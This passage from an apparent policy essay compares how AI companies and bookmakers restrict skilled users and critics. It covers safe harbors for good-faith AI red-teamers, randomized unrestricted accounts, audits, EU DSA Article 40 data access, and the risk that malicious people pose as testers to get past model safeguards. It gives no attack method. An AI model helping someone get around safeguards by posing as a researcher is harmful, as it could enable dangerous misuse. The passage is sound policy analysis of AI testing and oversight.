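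Longpre and colleagues proposed terms under which a tester who comes across confidential data must stop, report it immediately and delete any copies. Whether the firm deserved protection under such terms would depend on whether its agents had permission to test that software and what they did after they reached the records. The AI company would have reason to interpret its rules strictly, and the firm would have reason to make its discovery sound important, so it would help if an independent reviewer could examine both sides' logs. Fast AI agents also make the rule about stopping harder to follow, since an agent may open many more files before a person notices what it has found.

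A bounty can also be used to buy silence. The usual 90-day delay before publication gives a company time to fix a fault before criminals learn of it. If the company pays only people who agree never to publish, the fault may get fixed, but other companies and the public learn nothing from it.

### Leaving a random group unrestricted

A company can find out what its restrictions keep it from seeing by choosing some accounts at random and never restricting them. It has to choose them before it knows anything about the users' skill. The exempt accounts then start with the same mix of people as everyone else, and any later difference in who stays must come from the restrictions or from chance.

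Take a chatbot with a million users, 2% of them skilled, and the error and complaint rates used earlier. The company exempts 10,000 accounts. Elsewhere, its restrictions drive away 90% of the skilled users:

| | Exempt accounts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled share of remaining users | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Complaints per answer | 1.16% | 1.02% |
| Wrong answers, according to expert graders | 10% | 10% |

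Without the exempt group, the company would see its complaint rate fall to about 1.02% and might conclude that the chatbot had improved. The exempt group shows that the rate would still be 1.16% if the critics had stayed. If each user asks one question a day, this difference would be more than six times its standard error after a month. With only 1,000 exempt accounts, it would be about twice its standard error, which is barely enough to rule out chance.

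For a bookmaker, the same method solves the selective labels problem because it shows how customers picked out for limits would bet without them. The firm can't learn this from customers it has actually limited. Suppose a firm with a million customers exempts 20,000 from limits. Its usual software picks out 600 of them, and the firm records their names but takes no action. After a year of betting at normal stakes, 360 have consistently beaten the closing line and 240 have not, so 40% of the limits would have been mistakes.

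If each of the 600 customers stakes £20,000 a year and the 360 skilled ones win 5% of what they stake, the firm loses £360,000 a year to them. It offsets £240,000 of that by keeping 5% of what the other 240 stake, income it would lose if it limited them. The net cost is £120,000 a year, or 12p for each of the firm's customers, and the firm also gets the skilled customers' information about its odds.

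The firm has to keep the list of exempt accounts secret. Professionals already pay people to place bets for them, and they would pay much more for an account that no bookmaker would limit. Staff who tune the system shouldn't see the list either, because they could improve results only for those accounts, much as Meta's staff cleaned up the results of searches that regulators were likely to run.

A company can exempt someone from a rule it wrote by switching the rule off for them, but with a learned policy it doesn't know what to switch off. It could instead hide exempt users' histories from the model, so that the model can't easily recognize frequent critics. The model might still recognize expertise from the way someone writes. Comparing exempt accounts with the others also can't detect experts who leave because the product is poor, since they would leave both groups at the same rate.

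Exempting random accounts from the safeguards on hacking or biology would be reckless, because some would belong to criminals. A company could instead have experts review a random sample of blocked requests, without answering them, to estimate how many were harmless. But that wouldn't show whether the people it blocked later gave up on the product.

### Audits and better metrics

Outsiders can audit restrictions even if a company won't run an experiment. In September 2025, staff of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission suggested checking customers' stake factors and closing line values twice a year. Such an audit would show how many skilled bettors keep their normal limits only if it included customers at the default stake factor. The first study lacked closing line values for those customers.

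The staff also proposed researching two direct controls, both of which could backfire. One was a cap on the share of customers that a firm may limit. A firm with a small quota would presumably use it on the customers who cost it most, so a cap would help misjudged casual bettors but do little for skilled ones. The other was to make limits symmetrical around the normal maximum. In the staff's example, if the normal factor is 100 and the lowest factor for any customer is 1, the highest could be 199. Read literally, this would let a firm raise limits further for losing customers by cutting winners more severely. A firm that never cut anyone below 50 could raise its best losing customers only to 150, but cutting one winner to 1 would let it raise them to 199.

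An AI company could remove the reward for losing critics by continuing to count departed users at their last known complaint rate. In the example with 10,000 users, the overall rate would then stay at 1.16% when the skilled users leave. However, this method gives the company no particular reason to win them back.

Giving skilled users more weight helps keep them in the system only if their departure counts as a loss, as the earlier example of weighting complaints by payment showed. Heavier weights could also favor the adversaries that Hashimoto and colleagues warned about, since someone who complains constantly to get safeguards removed would look like a dissatisfied expert.

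Rewarding a product team for each confirmed error report would give it a reason to make more mistakes. It would be safer to track what share of the faults found by staff are also reported by outsiders before the fix is released. If that share falls from 30% to 10% while fixes take as long as before, the company is probably losing people who can find faults. Tracking this takes little work and doesn't require the company to decide which of its users are skilled.

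### A legal right to study a system

The European Union has given some researchers access to company data that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a researcher can ask a national regulator for approval to study data from a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and study risks to society that the law covers. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

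The regulator, not the company, decides who is a legitimate critic. This would have helped in a dispute like the one over the Ad Observatory, where Facebook made that decision itself.

Article 40 applies to AI models only indirectly. It covers designated services, which could include a chatbot or AI-written answers inside a large social network or search engine. It doesn't cover a model merely because many people use it, and it may not cover a company that sells developers access to a model. The article also gives researchers a right to data. Conversation records could show that experts had been getting worse answers, if the records included enough about each user and privacy rules allowed their release. But the article doesn't give researchers a right to probe a system with hostile questions or to keep an account, so an academic who wanted to test the chatbot herself would still need a safe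 harbor.

### The risk of letting in the wrong people

The main objection to all these protections is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. The two may send a model the same request, so a company that exempts good-faith testers from its safeguards will sometimes exempt an attacker.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who steals data or ignores the disclosure rules loses the protection, so malicious users gain nothing. They add that if only honest researchers obey a ban on testing, criminals will know more about a system's weaknesses than its defenders do.

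That reply works well for lawsuits, because a promise not to sue doesn't give anyone a more capable model, and terms of service deter few criminals. It works less well for suspensions and filters, which can stop harm while it is happening. A review six weeks later doesn't help if a model has already given someone instructions for a dangerous pathogen. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that separating legitimate research from misuse is the hard part of the technical promise, and suggest reviewing some exemptions in advance.

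Even a good review admits some people who intend harm. Suppose 10,000 people apply to test a model without its usual safeguards, and ten of them are malicious. The company's checks stop eight of the ten but also turn away 1,000 honest applicants. That leaves 8,990 honest testers and two malicious ones, so the program does more good than harm only if the average malicious tester does less than about 4,500 times as much harm as the average honest tester does good. Criminals may also steal an approved user's account, which is presumably why Anthropic requires approved users to have strong login security and is phasing out long-lived access keys.

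A malicious tester gains almost nothing from wrong tax advice, biased answers or sales pressure, so a company could promise not to suspend anyone for testing those subjects and skip the identity checks. For help with pathogens, the harm from trusting one malicious tester might outweigh the benefit of every honest tester's work. In that case, it seems reasonable to keep the safeguards on for nearly everyone and let a few vetted people test them under supervision, even though some good critics will be left out.
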